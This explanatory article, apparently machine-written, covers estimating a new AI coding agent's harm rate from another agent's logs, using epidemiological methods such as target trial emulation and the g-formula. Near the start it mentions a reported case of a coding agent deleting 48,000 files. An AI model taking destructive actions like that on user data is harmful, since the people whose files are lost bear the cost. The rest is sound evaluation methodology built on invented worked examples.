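# Judging a new AI policy's safety from logs generated by a different policy

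## The problem, the assumptions and an example log

Off-policy evaluation uses data from one policy to estimate how a different policy would perform. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes it as a sequence of decision rules that choose each action based on everything the agent has perceived and done so far. Many policies involve chance, so more exactly, a policy uses the history of a session to assign a probability to each possible next action. For an AI agent (a language model that works through a task by issuing commands and reading the results), the policy includes the model, the prompt, the tools and the sampling settings. Changing any of these creates a new policy, which may cause harm more or less often than the old one. The *logging policy* produced the records, and the *target policy*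 is the new one whose safety the developer wants to judge.

Epidemiologists have long faced this problem. They have records of patients whose doctors adjusted treatment from visit to visit, and they want to know how many of those patients would have died under a different treatment rule. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, call such a rule a treatment strategy, list "policy" among its synonyms, and date the first general theory for comparing strategies to Robins's 1986 work.

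### Why judge a new policy from old logs

A developer could measure how often a new agent causes harm by running it and counting. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) argues for an alternative because live runs cost money and some have side effects that nobody can undo. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes an alleged case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, links that make one Windows folder appear inside another. A developer who already has thousands of sessions from last month's agent would much rather use those to estimate how often the new one causes harm.

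The same motive is stronger in medicine. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, reviews attempts to learn treatment policies by computer and finds that most use past records because trying unsafe treatments on patients is unacceptable. Zhao also warns that a good score on historical data does not show that a policy improves care. Zhao ranks six kinds of evidence and places off-policy evaluation third, after a check that the data can support the comparison and well before a prospective trial.

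### What a log contains

A log is a collection of sessions, each of them one task from start to finish. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $O_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. The history at that step is everything up to the moment of choice:

$$H_t = (O_1, A_1, O_2, A_2, \dots, A_{t-1}, O_t).$$

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The observation is the current web page and the user's instruction. The action is a line of text, such as a search or a click on "buy now", and the site returns the next page. For a safety evaluation, the log must also record an outcome $Y$, equal to 1 if the session ended in a defined harm and 0 otherwise.

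Real agents leave messier records. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) distinguishes model calls, tool calls, retrievals, memory reads and writes, and branches, and argues that what a provider chooses to record determines what anyone can estimate later. Providers do not yet face much legal pressure over what they record. The European Union's AI Act requires record-keeping for high-risk systems, but according to Mahale, the Union has postponed the start of this requirement from August 2026 to December 2027.

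The terms of the two fields line up as follows.

| Epidemiology | AI agent logs |
|---|---|
| Patient | Session |
| Visit | Step |
| Treatment | Action |
| Symptom or test result | Observation |
| Death | Harm |
| Doctors' actual prescribing | Logging policy |
| Treatment strategy under study | Target policy |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) proves that the average outcome of a treatment strategy equals the value of a policy in reinforcement learning if the state is the full history, the only reward is the final outcome, and assumptions like those below hold.

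Both problems are hard because of what happens between decisions. Didelez explains in *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology* that a sequence of treatments needs different methods from a single treatment, because events between two treatments can be effects of the earlier one and causes of the later one. HIV care is the usual example. Until 2016, according to *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies*, doctors started antiretroviral drugs only when a patient's count of CD4 immune cells fell below a threshold. The drugs then raised the count, the count guided further treatment, and both affected the patient's outcome. Hernán and Robins call this treatment-confounder feedback, where a confounder is a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome. For a coding agent, an error message can play the same role as the CD4 count. A hasty edit makes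 an error more likely, the error changes what the agent does next, and either may lead to data loss.

### The quantity to estimate

Write $\pi(a \mid h)$ for the probability that the target policy takes action $a$ after history $h$, and $b(a \mid h)$ for the same probability under the logging policy. The value of $b$ for the action in the log, $b(A_t \mid H_t)$, is that action's *propensity*. Now let $Y^{\pi}$ be the outcome that a session would have had if the target policy had chosen every action in it. The harm rate of the target policy is

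$$R(\pi) = \Pr(Y^{\pi} = 1),$$

the share of sessions that would have ended in harm if the target policy had run all of them. "All" matters. The developers of *gfoRmula*, a software package for such estimates in medicine, describe their target in the same way, as the risk if every individual in the study population had received the intervention. A session in which the logging policy did something quite different still belongs in the calculation, since the new policy would have had to deal with that user and that task too.

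The log records only one outcome for each session. It doesn't contain how the session would have gone after other actions, and more logging can't add that information. Estimating the new policy's average outcome over many sessions is a more modest goal, and a log is enough for this under three assumptions.

### Three assumptions

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) states consistency, sequential exchangeability and overlap for AI agents in nearly the form that epidemiologists use. It also requires that sessions not interfere with one another, for example by editing the same code repository at once.

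*Consistency* connects the logged outcome to the hypothetical one. Let $\bar a = (a_1, \dots, a_T)$ be a whole sequence of actions and $Y^{\bar a}$ the outcome that a session would have under it. Then

$$\text{if } (A_1, \dots, A_T) = \bar a, \quad \text{then } Y = Y^{\bar a},$$

and likewise for the observations along the way. In words, a logged action had the effect that it would have had if the target policy had taken it. This would be trivial if action labels were exact, and they seldom are. The economics survey works through STAR\*D, a depression trial with 4,041 patients, in which analysts coded each later decision as either switching the treatment or augmenting it. Both labels cover several treatments, so the comparison has a clear meaning only once it is settled how a patient under each label gets a particular one. "Acts directly" has the same weakness. It might stand for overwriting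 one file or for deleting a directory, and a new model may do more of the latter under the same label. Zhao mentions another trap in hospital data, where a recorded action may be an order that nobody carried out. An agent log has its own version if it lists proposed commands, some of which a permission check then blocked.

*Sequential exchangeability* concerns the reasons behind the logged actions. At every step $t$, among sessions whose earlier actions agree with $\bar a$,

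$$(Y^{\bar a},\; O^{\bar a}_{t+1}, \dots, O^{\bar a}_{T}) \;\perp\; A_t \;\mid\; H_t,$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the superscripts mark what would have happened under $\bar a$. Take all the sessions with one and the same recorded history. The condition is that those in which the agent went on to act directly were neither more nor less headed for trouble than the rest. An experimenter can guarantee this with a coin. Sawarni and colleagues did so when they let chance decide, with probability one half at each eligible point, whether a tool call that the agent proposed went to review or straight to execution.

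Ordinary logs lack that guarantee. A *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the logged action and the outcome, breaks the assumption. Suppose an agent saw that a folder had no backup and acted cautiously because of it, but the log didn't record what the agent had seen. Its cautious sessions would then include many of the dangerous ones, and caution would look worse than it is. Hernán and Robins stress that data alone can never establish that the recorded history is sufficient. Even so, *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) calls this condition the field's canonical assumption. AI developers can defend it more easily than epidemiologists can, because they can often record the exact probabilities with which their agent chose its actions.

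*Overlap*, which epidemiologists call positivity, requires that the logging policy sometimes did whatever the target policy would do in the same situation. For every history $h$ that the target policy could reach,

$$\text{if } \pi(a \mid h) > 0, \quad \text{then } b(a \mid h) > 0.$$

The logging policy may take actions that the target policy never would, so Hernán and Robins require positivity only for histories consistent with the strategy of interest. Strictly, any probability above zero is enough, but the economics survey adds that a stable estimate needs probabilities well above zero.

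Consistency and exchangeability let us treat a frequency in the log, such as how often a direct action after an error ended in harm, as the risk of the same action under another policy. Overlap determines which target policies the log contains the necessary frequencies for.

### A coding agent with two decisions

In an invented example small enough to work through by hand, a coding agent makes two decisions per session. At step 1 it either acts cautiously ($A_1 = 0$), say by making a backup and testing its change on a copy, or acts directly ($A_1 = 1$), by changing the user's files in place. An error then appears ($O_2 = 1$) or does not ($O_2 = 0$). At step 2 the agent again acts cautiously or directly. The session may then end in harm, meaning that the user's data is lost.

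The logging policy acts directly at step 1 with probability 0.5. At step 2, regardless of its first action, it acts directly with probability 0.25 if there was no error and 0.5 if there was one. This increase is plausible because an agent that has hit an error may try a blunter fix. Nothing else influences the policy's choices, so exchangeability holds by construction, as does consistency. The log has 20,000 sessions.

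| Step 1 | Error | Step 2 | Sessions | Harms | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | No | Cautious | 6,000 | 60 | 1% |
| Cautious | No | Direct | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| Cautious | Yes | Cautious | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Cautious | Yes | Direct | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| Direct | No | Cautious | 4,500 | 45 | 1% |
| Direct | No | Direct | 1,500 | 30 | 2% |
| Direct | Yes | Cautious | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |
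| Direct | Yes | Direct | 2,000 | 240 | 12% |

The layout resembles one that Hernán and Robins use for an imaginary HIV trial of 32,000 patients that has two treatment decisions and a CD4 measurement between them.

Harm occurred in 655 sessions, a logged harm rate of 3.275%. The last column shows that once the error and the second action are known, the first action makes no further difference to the risk. The first action affects the risk through the errors it causes, which appeared in 20% of sessions after a cautious start and 40% after a direct one. Errors also changed the odds of a direct second action, so the example contains treatment-confounder feedback in about the smallest possible form.

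Suppose the developer now considers a faster agent that always acts directly. What would its harm rate be? Overlap is no obstacle, since the logging policy acted directly in every situation with probability at least 0.25. The tempting move is to pick out the sessions in which the old agent happened to behave as the new one would, and count. There are 1,500 without an error and 2,000 with one, and they contain 30 and 240 harms:

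$$\frac{30 + 240}{1{,}500 + 2{,}000} = \frac{270}{3{,}500} \approx 7.7\%.$$

The always-direct policy's actual harm rate is 6.0%, which the g-formula, a method from epidemiology, recovers from the same table.

The count is wrong because the matching sessions are unrepresentative. After a direct first step, errors appeared in 4,000 of 10,000 sessions, and an agent that always acted directly would meet them at the same 40% rate. Among the 3,500 matching sessions, however, 2,000 had an error, or 57%. The logging policy was twice as likely to act directly after an error as without one, so errors are overrepresented among the sessions with a direct second step. A log ten times the size would still give 7.7%, with less sampling error but the same bias.

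Counting only matching sessions makes the direct agent look more harmful than it is and the cautious agent look less harmful. For an agent that always acts cautiously, the matching sessions are 7,000 with 100 harms, or 1.4%. This rate is too low because errors appeared in only 14% of those sessions, against 20% of all sessions with a cautious start. The economics survey has a simulated case in which the same kind of mistake reverses a recommendation. In its model of a home-visit programme, struggling families receive more visits. A regression of outcomes on the number of visits, with no adjustment for how each family was doing, makes the visits look harmful and leads to a policy of never visiting anyone, which achieves 81% of the value of the best policy.

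Counting matching sessions would have worked for the always-direct agent if the old agent's second choice had not depended on errors. Hernán and Robins point out that this is not enough when the new agent's choices also depend on what happens in the session, for instance if it acts directly unless an error appears. Counting then gives the right answer only if the old agent chose between its two actions with exactly even odds wherever the new agent's choice depends on earlier events.

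## Defining the comparison before opening the logs

Counting the matching sessions gave 7.7% instead of 6.0%, even though the log in that example had no gaps. Errors like this often come from decisions made before anyone fits a model, about which sessions to count and when to start counting. Epidemiologists guard against them with *target trial emulation*. They write down the randomised experiment they would run if they could, then imitate each part of it with the records they have. *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) shows that an analysis can fail to imitate the trial even when it adjusts for every confounder.

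For an AI agent, the target trial would randomly assign each incoming task to the old agent or the new one and count the harms from each. The log already records the old agent's harms. Medical records usually include some patients who took each treatment, but nobody has run the new agent yet, so an evaluator has to estimate its harms from logged sessions, or parts of them, in which the old agent did what the new one would have done. Writing the trial down first makes clear what the evaluator needs to estimate from those sessions.

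### What the protocol must specify

Hernán and colleagues work with an imaginary trial of aspirin after colon cancer surgery. A trial of the coding agent would need the same items.

| Item | Aspirin trial | Agent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Patients who survived a month after a first colon cancer operation and have never taken daily aspirin | Requests to change files in an existing project |
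| Strategies | Start daily aspirin at once, or take none | Old agent or new agent, each specified in full |
| Time zero | Random assignment, one month after surgery | Arrival of the request, before the agent's first action |
| Follow-up | Five years, or until death | Until seven days after the session ends |
| Outcome | Death | Loss of user data that nobody can restore |

*Eligibility* may depend only on information that existed at time zero. Dropping sessions that ended within a few steps, on the grounds that nothing happened in them, breaks this rule because their length was not yet known. It would also remove a session in which an agent deletes the wrong directory at step 2 and then stops. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of knee replacement with the same flaw. The study included only patients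 who supplied data 12 months after surgery, which biases the result if the type of operation affects who replies and if something like persistent pain affects both the reply and the outcome.

*Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, the 2025 TARGET guideline by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, calls for the *strategies* to be described in enough detail that someone could carry them out. "The new model" is too vague. The protocol should give the model version, system prompt, tools and their versions, permissions, sampling settings and step limit, and state whether human reviewers count as part of the environment.

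*Time zero* is the moment when a session becomes eligible, gets its policy and starts to count. If the developer has changed only how the agent handles deletions, time zero could be the moment when a user asks for a deletion, which may happen several times in a long session. Hernán and colleagues discuss a woman who is eligible for a trial of hormone therapy in each of 120 months. An analyst can set time zero at the first of these months, at a random one, or at each of them as if each were a different person, provided the margin of error accounts for counting the same woman repeatedly.

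*Follow-up* has to last long enough for harm to surface, since a user may not notice a missing file for days. The last week of a log may look safe only because complaints haven't arrived yet.

The comparison also needs a rule for sessions that were cut short. Bucher and Chammartin (2025), in *Strengthening health technology assessment for cancer treatments in Europe*, count the handling of events after assignment as part of the definition of a treatment effect. If a step limit stopped a session before any harm occurred, and the new agent will work under the same limit, the session counts as harmless. A logging outage is different because the session had an outcome that nobody recorded. If an outage hides the outcomes of 2,000 sessions out of 10,000 at random, and the other 8,000 contain 80 harms, the harm rate is about 1%, but an analyst who counts the 2,000 as harmless will report 0.8%.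 *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) deals with a similar error in survival times, which are underestimated if the analyst ignores what might have happened after the cut-off. It corrects for this by giving complete records extra weight according to the estimated probability of a cut-off. This works when the log contains the reasons for the cut-offs, but it is harder to correct for users who press "stop" because they saw something alarming on their own screen that the log doesn't show.

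TARGET has 21 items, and its core is a pair of lists, one describing the trial and the other describing how the data stand in for each part of it. Medical researchers evidently needed such a guideline, since Hansford (2023) found that 57% of 200 studies that explicitly set out to emulate a target trial did not describe the protocol of the trial and its emulation. Lumbard (2025), in *Raising the bar for causal inference*, announced that the journal *PLOS Medicine* asks new submissions to follow TARGET. The guideline covers medical studies that emulate a trial with parallel groups, but the two lists suit an agent log well. If the developer can't complete the data list, for example because the log doesn't record permissions, it is better to find this out before seeing any harm counts. A developer who wants to ship the new agent has an interest in the result, and after seeing the counts can change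 a follow-up window or an eligibility rule without meaning to bias it.

### Time zero and immortal time

*Immortal time* is a period of follow-up in which members of a group could not have suffered the outcome, because the analyst defined the group by something that happened later. Hernán and colleagues give the example of an "aspirin group" made up of patients who filled at least three prescriptions. If filling three prescriptions takes a year, everyone in the group must have survived that year, so aspirin will seem to save lives even if it does nothing.

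The same thing happens easily with agents. Suppose a developer wonders whether the agent should run an integrity check on the user's files halfway through each task, and suppose that the check is in fact useless. The log has 10,000 sessions, and any harm ends the session. In the first half of the task, 200 sessions end in harm. In each of the 9,800 that remain, a coin toss decides whether the agent runs the check, and 2% of them go on to end in harm either way. Sorting the sessions by what the agent did gives this:

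| Group | Sessions | Harms | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the check | 4,900 | 98 | 2.0% |
| Never ran the check | 5,100 | 298 | 5.8% |

The useless check appears to prevent about two thirds of the harm because all 200 early harms were counted in the second group. Those sessions ended before the agent could run anything. Adjusting for confounders can't fix this, because a coin flip determined which sessions got the check and so there are no confounders.

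One repair is to start the clock at the halfway point, which gives 2.0% on both sides. That is a fair comparison, but it leaves out the early harms, so 2.0% is not the harm rate of either policy. Hansford and colleagues describe a repair for the whole session, *clone-censor-weight*. The analyst makes two copies of every session and assigns one to "always check" and the other to "never check". Both copies of an early harm count, one against each policy. At the halfway point the analyst drops whichever copy no longer agrees with what the agent did. Half the copies under each policy survive this, so each survivor counts double from then on:

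$$\frac{200 + 2 \times 98}{10{,}000} = 3.96\%$$

under both policies, which is correct.

Errors of similar size occur in medicine. Hansford and colleagues report a reanalysis of data on a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The results are hazard ratios, which compare the rate of deaths or other events in two groups and fall below 1 when the treated group does better. An analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56. Emulating a trial with the same data gave 1.12, which was compatible with the actual trial's result.

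Comparing sessions by duration can also mislead. *Estimating treatment duration effects via clone-censor-weight* (2026) gives a constructed example in which five years of treatment appears better than two, although the true difference is zero, because patients must survive for five years to be treated for five. Similarly, if serious harms end an agent's sessions, those with more than 50 steps will look safer than shorter ones, and someone may wrongly conclude that the agent should take more steps.

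Carelessly moving the start of follow-up creates a different bias. Hubbard (2024), in *Target Trial Emulation*, illustrates both with a study of Covid-19 vaccines. Grouping people by whether they received a second dose, while counting from the first, produces immortal time. Selection bias arises when people are grouped at the first dose but counted from the second, because only those who got both doses remain. An evaluator who assigned whole agents at the start of the task but counted harms only from the halfway point would make the second mistake, and an agent that does most of its damage early would look safer than it is.

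### How much the design changes the answer

The best-known case is hormone therapy after menopause. In *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*, Grodstein, Manson and colleagues followed 70,533 women in the Nurses' Health Study. After adjustment for age, weight, smoking and other risk factors, current hormone users' risk of major coronary events was 0.61 times that of women who had never used hormones. The Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial, then found more coronary heart disease among women assigned to oestrogen plus progestin than among those assigned to placebo.

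Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalyzed the nurses' data by comparing women who were starting the therapy with women who were not, as the trial had done. The apparent protection disappeared. The hazard ratio was 1.42 over the first two years and 0.96 over the whole follow-up. Both confidence intervals include 1, so the reanalysis is better evidence against a protective effect than for a harmful one. Much of the original problem came from studying "current users". Women who had a heart attack soon after starting hormones were less likely to be in that group, so it over-represented women who had tolerated the therapy. An agent's long-standing customers are a similar group, because customers whose data it destroyed in the first week have probably left.

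The 2008 study attributes most of the remaining disagreement between the trial and the reanalysis to length of follow-up and time since menopause. *Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease by age* gives trial results that fit this explanation, with a hazard ratio of 0.76 for women less than 10 years past menopause and 1.28 for those at least 20 years past it. So eligibility matters even when time zero is right. A log full of small personal scripts may give the correct harm rate for those scripts but be a poor guide to an agent that will mostly work on company databases.

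Two studies measured how well emulation works across many trials, which one famous reversal can't show. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports on RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that emulated 32 drug trials with US insurance claims and registered every protocol before analysing outcomes. The correlation between the emulated and actual effects was 0.82 overall, 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design and measurements the team could imitate closely with claims data, and 0.53 for the other 16. The team divided the trials this way after seeing the results. It had also chosen trials that looked feasible to emulate, so 0.82 is close to a best case. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.58 across 106 pairs of emulations and trials, and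 0.83 in the 62 closer emulations. Some of these pairs come from RCT-DUPLICATE, so the two results are not independent, but closer emulations agreed better with the trials in both.

A good average is also of limited use to someone making a single decision. In the RCT-DUPLICATE pair for the IMPACT trial, the trial found that the treatment reduced events, with a ratio of 0.85. The emulation gave 1.13, with a confidence interval entirely on the harmful side. Pearce (2023), in *Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies*, objects that emulation is no better than a standard observational analysis when confounding is intractable. This is right, and it also applies to agents. A protocol prevents the errors that analysts introduce themselves, which are common. Hansford and colleagues cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which over 75% had at least one avoidable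 bias from a misaligned time zero.

### When the same action has different effects

The protocol must also define what counts as the same action, because consistency fails if a single name covers several versions of a tool. Suppose a log contains 10,000 calls to a "delete" tool. In 9,000 of them, the tool moved files to a recycle bin, and 9 calls ended in harm. After an update, the tool erased files permanently, and 30 of the remaining 1,000 calls ended in harm. The harm rate across the whole log is 0.39%, but the new agent will have only the updated tool, whose rate is 3%.

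Permissions cause the same problem. When the old agent ran a command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, we learn little about what the same command would do with write access to live data. We can include the version and the permission in the action's label, or restrict eligibility to sessions with the current set-up. Either choice shrinks the usable log, possibly to nothing if the update is recent, but the old calls never contained the information we need.

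Consistency also fails under *interference*, when one session's actions change another session's outcome. Vaccination is the classic medical example, since one person's dose also protects the people around them. Agents that share a code repository, a database or a memory store can affect one another's outcomes too.

Suppose two sessions always work on a repository at once. If both act directly, each loses data with probability 4%; otherwise neither does. The old agent acts directly a quarter of the time, independently in each session. A direct session in the log therefore has a 25% chance of a direct partner, and its harm rate is $0.25 \times 4\% = 1\%$. If a new agent that always acts directly replaces the old one everywhere, every session will have a direct partner and the harm rate will be 4%. Any method that assumes sessions don't affect each other will estimate 1%, however large the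 log. Even a live pilot that gives the new agent to 5% of sessions would miss most of this increase, because nearly all of those sessions would be paired with the old agent.

An evaluator can get the right answer by treating the repository, with both its sessions, as the unit of analysis. Both sessions acted directly in one sixteenth of the logged pairs, which is enough to estimate the 4%. But that fraction shrinks quickly as the number of sessions grows. With ten sessions per repository, all ten would have acted directly in about one repository in a million.

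### The grader as a diagnostic test

No one can read every session in a large log, so developers often use a language model to flag the sessions that ended in harm. This grader has a *sensitivity* (the share of harmful sessions that it flags) and a *specificity* (the share of harmless sessions that it passes). Suppose these are 90% and 99.5%, and the true harm rate is 0.1%. In 100,000 sessions, 100 are harmful and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 0.5% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 500. The measured harm rate is therefore 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate, and about 85% of the flags are false alarms.

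If the error rates are known, simple algebra undoes the damage. Write $\theta$ for the true harm rate, $p$ for the reported one, and $Se$ and $Sp$ for sensitivity and specificity. Then

$$p = Se\,\theta + (1 - Sp)(1 - \theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Here it gives the correct rate, $(0.005895 + 0.995 - 1)/0.895 = 0.1\%$.

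In practice, evaluators have to estimate the grader's error rates by checking it against human labels, and they need many labels when harms are rare. If they check 2,000 harmless sessions, the specificity estimate has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points, which is larger than the harm rate. Reducing it to 0.02 points would take about 124,000 harmless sessions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected estimate when the error rates come from such a sample, and anyone who uses the correction should report one.

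Even a perfectly measured correction can mislead if it comes from the wrong policy. The last column of the following table always uses the old agent's error rates.

| Policy | True harm rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported | "Corrected" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 0.1% | 90% | 99.5% | 0.59% | 0.10% |
| New agent, more false alarms | 0.1% | 90% | 99.3% | 0.79% | 0.32% |
| New agent, more missed harms | 0.3% | 30% | 99.5% | 0.59% | 0.10% |

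In the middle row, a drop of 0.2 points in specificity makes an equally safe agent look three times as harmful. The error in the last row is worse because it hides real harm. The new agent causes three times as much harm as the old one, but in forms that the grader catches a third as often, so both the reported and the corrected figures match the old agent's.

A sensitivity of 30% is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language model grading conversations with deployed transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one part of the data it flagged nothing, and a rate of zero from such a grader gives almost no information about the true rate.

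Reusing a correction across models assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for each model, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls *judge invariance*. Researchers sometimes rely on this assumption without testing it. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) calibrated a classifier on pairs of peer reviews that involved AI reviewers, then also applied the correction to pairs of human reviews, and acknowledged that nobody had checked whether the error rates carried over.

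This problem also affects off-policy estimates, even though the grader reads only the old agent's sessions. The estimate gives extra weight to sessions that resemble the new agent's behaviour, and the grader may be worse at exactly those. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same difficulty in content moderation, where the items with the most weight may also be the hardest to label. Its solution is to have people check a random sample drawn in the same way as the main one, and to compute the error rates with the same weights as the estimate. An evaluator of agents can do the same, in effect auditing the grader separately for each policy. This check can't cover kinds of harm that the old agent never caused, because the logs contain no examples of them on which to test the grader.

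## Predicting harm by modelling what follows each action: the g-formula

An evaluator has to estimate the new agent's harm rate from the old agent's log. In the two-step coding example, counting matching sessions gave 7.7% for the always-direct agent instead of the correct 6.0%. Comparing sessions with the same error status, the standard way to adjust for differences between the groups, also gives a wrong answer. Understanding why leads almost directly to the g-formula.

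### The error is both a confounder and an effect

The error confounds the second action but is also an effect of the first. It occurs after 20% of cautious starts and 40% of direct ones. Because of this treatment-confounder feedback, an evaluator with only ordinary tools has two bad options.

An evaluator who ignores whether the agent had already hit an error will overstate the harm caused by a direct second action. Among sessions that started with a direct action, 7.7% of those with a direct second action ended in harm, against 1.9% of those with a cautious one, a gap of 5.8 percentage points. The second action causes only 3.8 of those points. The other 2 arise because the old agent tended to act directly when it had already hit an error, so the evaluator attributes to the action some harm that was due to the error.

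The other option is to adjust for errors, but the estimate then leaves out the harm that a direct start does by causing them. Among sessions with the same error status and the same second action, cautious and direct starts have identical harm rates, so the first action appears to have no effect. Ordinary standardisation, which weights each group by its frequency in the whole log, gives the same result. Errors appeared in 30% of all sessions, so a direct second action gets a harm rate of 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5.0% whatever the first action was. University of Oxford's *Time-varying confounding* shows the same dilemma in a causal diagram, where including the intermediate variable blocks the path from the first treatment to the outcome.

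| Policy | Matching sessions | Ordinary adjustment | Actual harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, then direct | 7.7% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Cautious, then direct | 5.3% | 5.0% | 4.0% |

The errors can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, invented a cohort of 15,000 people and listed what would happen to each group under every treatment sequence, so the true risks are known. Treating people at both visits lowers their risk from 66% to 48%. The raw comparison shows the risk rising from 39% to 51%, and ordinary standardisation gives 59% with or without treatment.

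Adjustment can also produce an effect that doesn't exist if something unrecorded causes both errors and harm. In a modified version of the example, half of all projects are fragile, and 9% of sessions on fragile projects end in harm, compared with 1% on sound ones, whatever the agent does. On fragile projects, errors follow 30% of cautious starts and 50% of direct ones. On sound projects, they follow 10% and 30%. The agent's first action now affects how often errors occur but has no effect on harm.

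Among sessions with an error, acting directly looks safer than starting cautiously, with harm in 6% of sessions against 7%. After a cautious start, an error is a strong sign of a fragile project, and 75% of these projects are fragile. After a direct start, errors are common even on sound projects, so only 62.5% are fragile. Acting directly also looks slightly safer among sessions without an error, with harm in 4.3% against 4.5%. Epidemiologists call the error a *collider*, a variable with two causes. Comparing sessions with the same value of a collider can make its causes look related when they aren't.

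Hernán and Robins built their imaginary HIV trial to show this. The treatment has no effect on anyone, yet patients treated at both visits score 13.3 points worse on a health measure than patients never treated, and still 8 points worse after adjustment for CD4 count. They add that using a regression instead of the table doesn't help, because a regression that includes CD4 count also compares patients within levels of it.

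### Deriving the formula

Fix two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and imagine every session run with both. Some of those sessions would meet an error and some would not, so the harm rate splits into two parts:

$$\Pr(Y^{a_1,a_2}=1)=\sum_{o}\Pr(O_2^{a_1}=o)\,\Pr(Y^{a_1,a_2}=1\mid O_2^{a_1}=o).$$

Everything on the right is still hypothetical. The assumptions turn it into quantities from the log, one step at a time. By exchangeability at step 1, the sessions in which the agent really took $a_1$ are representative of all sessions, and by consistency the errors in them are the errors that $a_1$ would produce. By exchangeability at step 2, among sessions with that first action and a given error status, those that went on to $a_2$ are representative of the rest, and their logged outcomes are the outcomes we want. Therefore

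$$\Pr(Y^{a_1,a_2}=1)=\sum_{o}\Pr(O_2=o\mid A_1=a_1)\,\Pr(Y=1\mid A_1=a_1,\,O_2=o,\,A_2=a_2).$$

This is Robins's g-formula for two steps. Overlap guarantees that the log has sessions from which to calculate the last factor. The formula differs from ordinary standardisation only in its weights, which are the error frequencies after the chosen first action instead of the frequencies in the log as a whole. For the agent that always acts directly,

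$$0.6 \times 2\% + 0.4 \times 12\% = 6.0\%,$$

and for a cautious first step followed by a direct one,

$$0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 12\% = 4.0\%.$$

The first action therefore adds two percentage points of harm, all through errors. (Weighting the logged sessions also gives 6.0%.) The formula also handles the fragile projects correctly, giving 5.0% for both starts, even though the log doesn't record which projects were fragile. An unrecorded cause of errors and harm doesn't bias the estimate as long as any influence it had on the agent's choices came through variables the log records.

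For a session of $T$ steps and a policy that may involve chance, the same argument applies at each step. With $h_t$ for the history at step $t$,

$$R(\pi)=\sum_{o_1,a_1,\dots,o_T,a_T}\Pr(Y=1\mid h_T,a_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\pi(a_t\mid h_t),$$

where the first observation has no history before it. The log supplies the probabilities of each observation and of harm, and the new policy supplies $\pi$. Nothing else changes between the old agent and the new one, because the environment's response to an action, given the full history, doesn't depend on which policy chose the action.

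The formula covers agents that react to events. For an agent that acts directly unless an error appears, it gives 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.8%, whereas counting matching sessions would give 3.1%. Putting the old policy's probabilities in place of $\pi$ tests the arithmetic because, as Hernán and Robins point out, the result must equal the average outcome in the data, which here is 3.275%.

That test can't detect a missing variable, though. If the log had not recorded errors, the formula would have nothing to sum over and would reduce to the harm rate among matching sessions. It would return 7.7% and still pass the test.

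### Simulating forwards or regressing backwards

The calculation takes only four lines because the example has so few histories. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each of 50 steps, there are about $10^{30}$ possible histories. Real agents read and write free text, so long sessions hardly ever repeat. The evaluator therefore has to replace the table's frequencies with fitted models, and can then work forward from the first step or backward from the last.

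The g-formula works forwards, by simulating sessions under the new policy. The evaluator fits one model that predicts the next observation from the history and the latest action, and another that predicts whether a session ends in harm. Each simulated session starts from a logged request. The new policy chooses an action, the first model generates the next observation, and this repeats until the session ends. In 10,000 simulated sessions of the always-direct agent, about 4,000 meet an error. Of those, 480 end in harm, as do 120 of the other 6,000, for a total of 600, or 6.0%. Epidemiologists call this method the parametric g-formula when the models have a fixed form with a limited number of coefficients to fit. Reinforcement learning researchers call it model-based off-policy evaluation.

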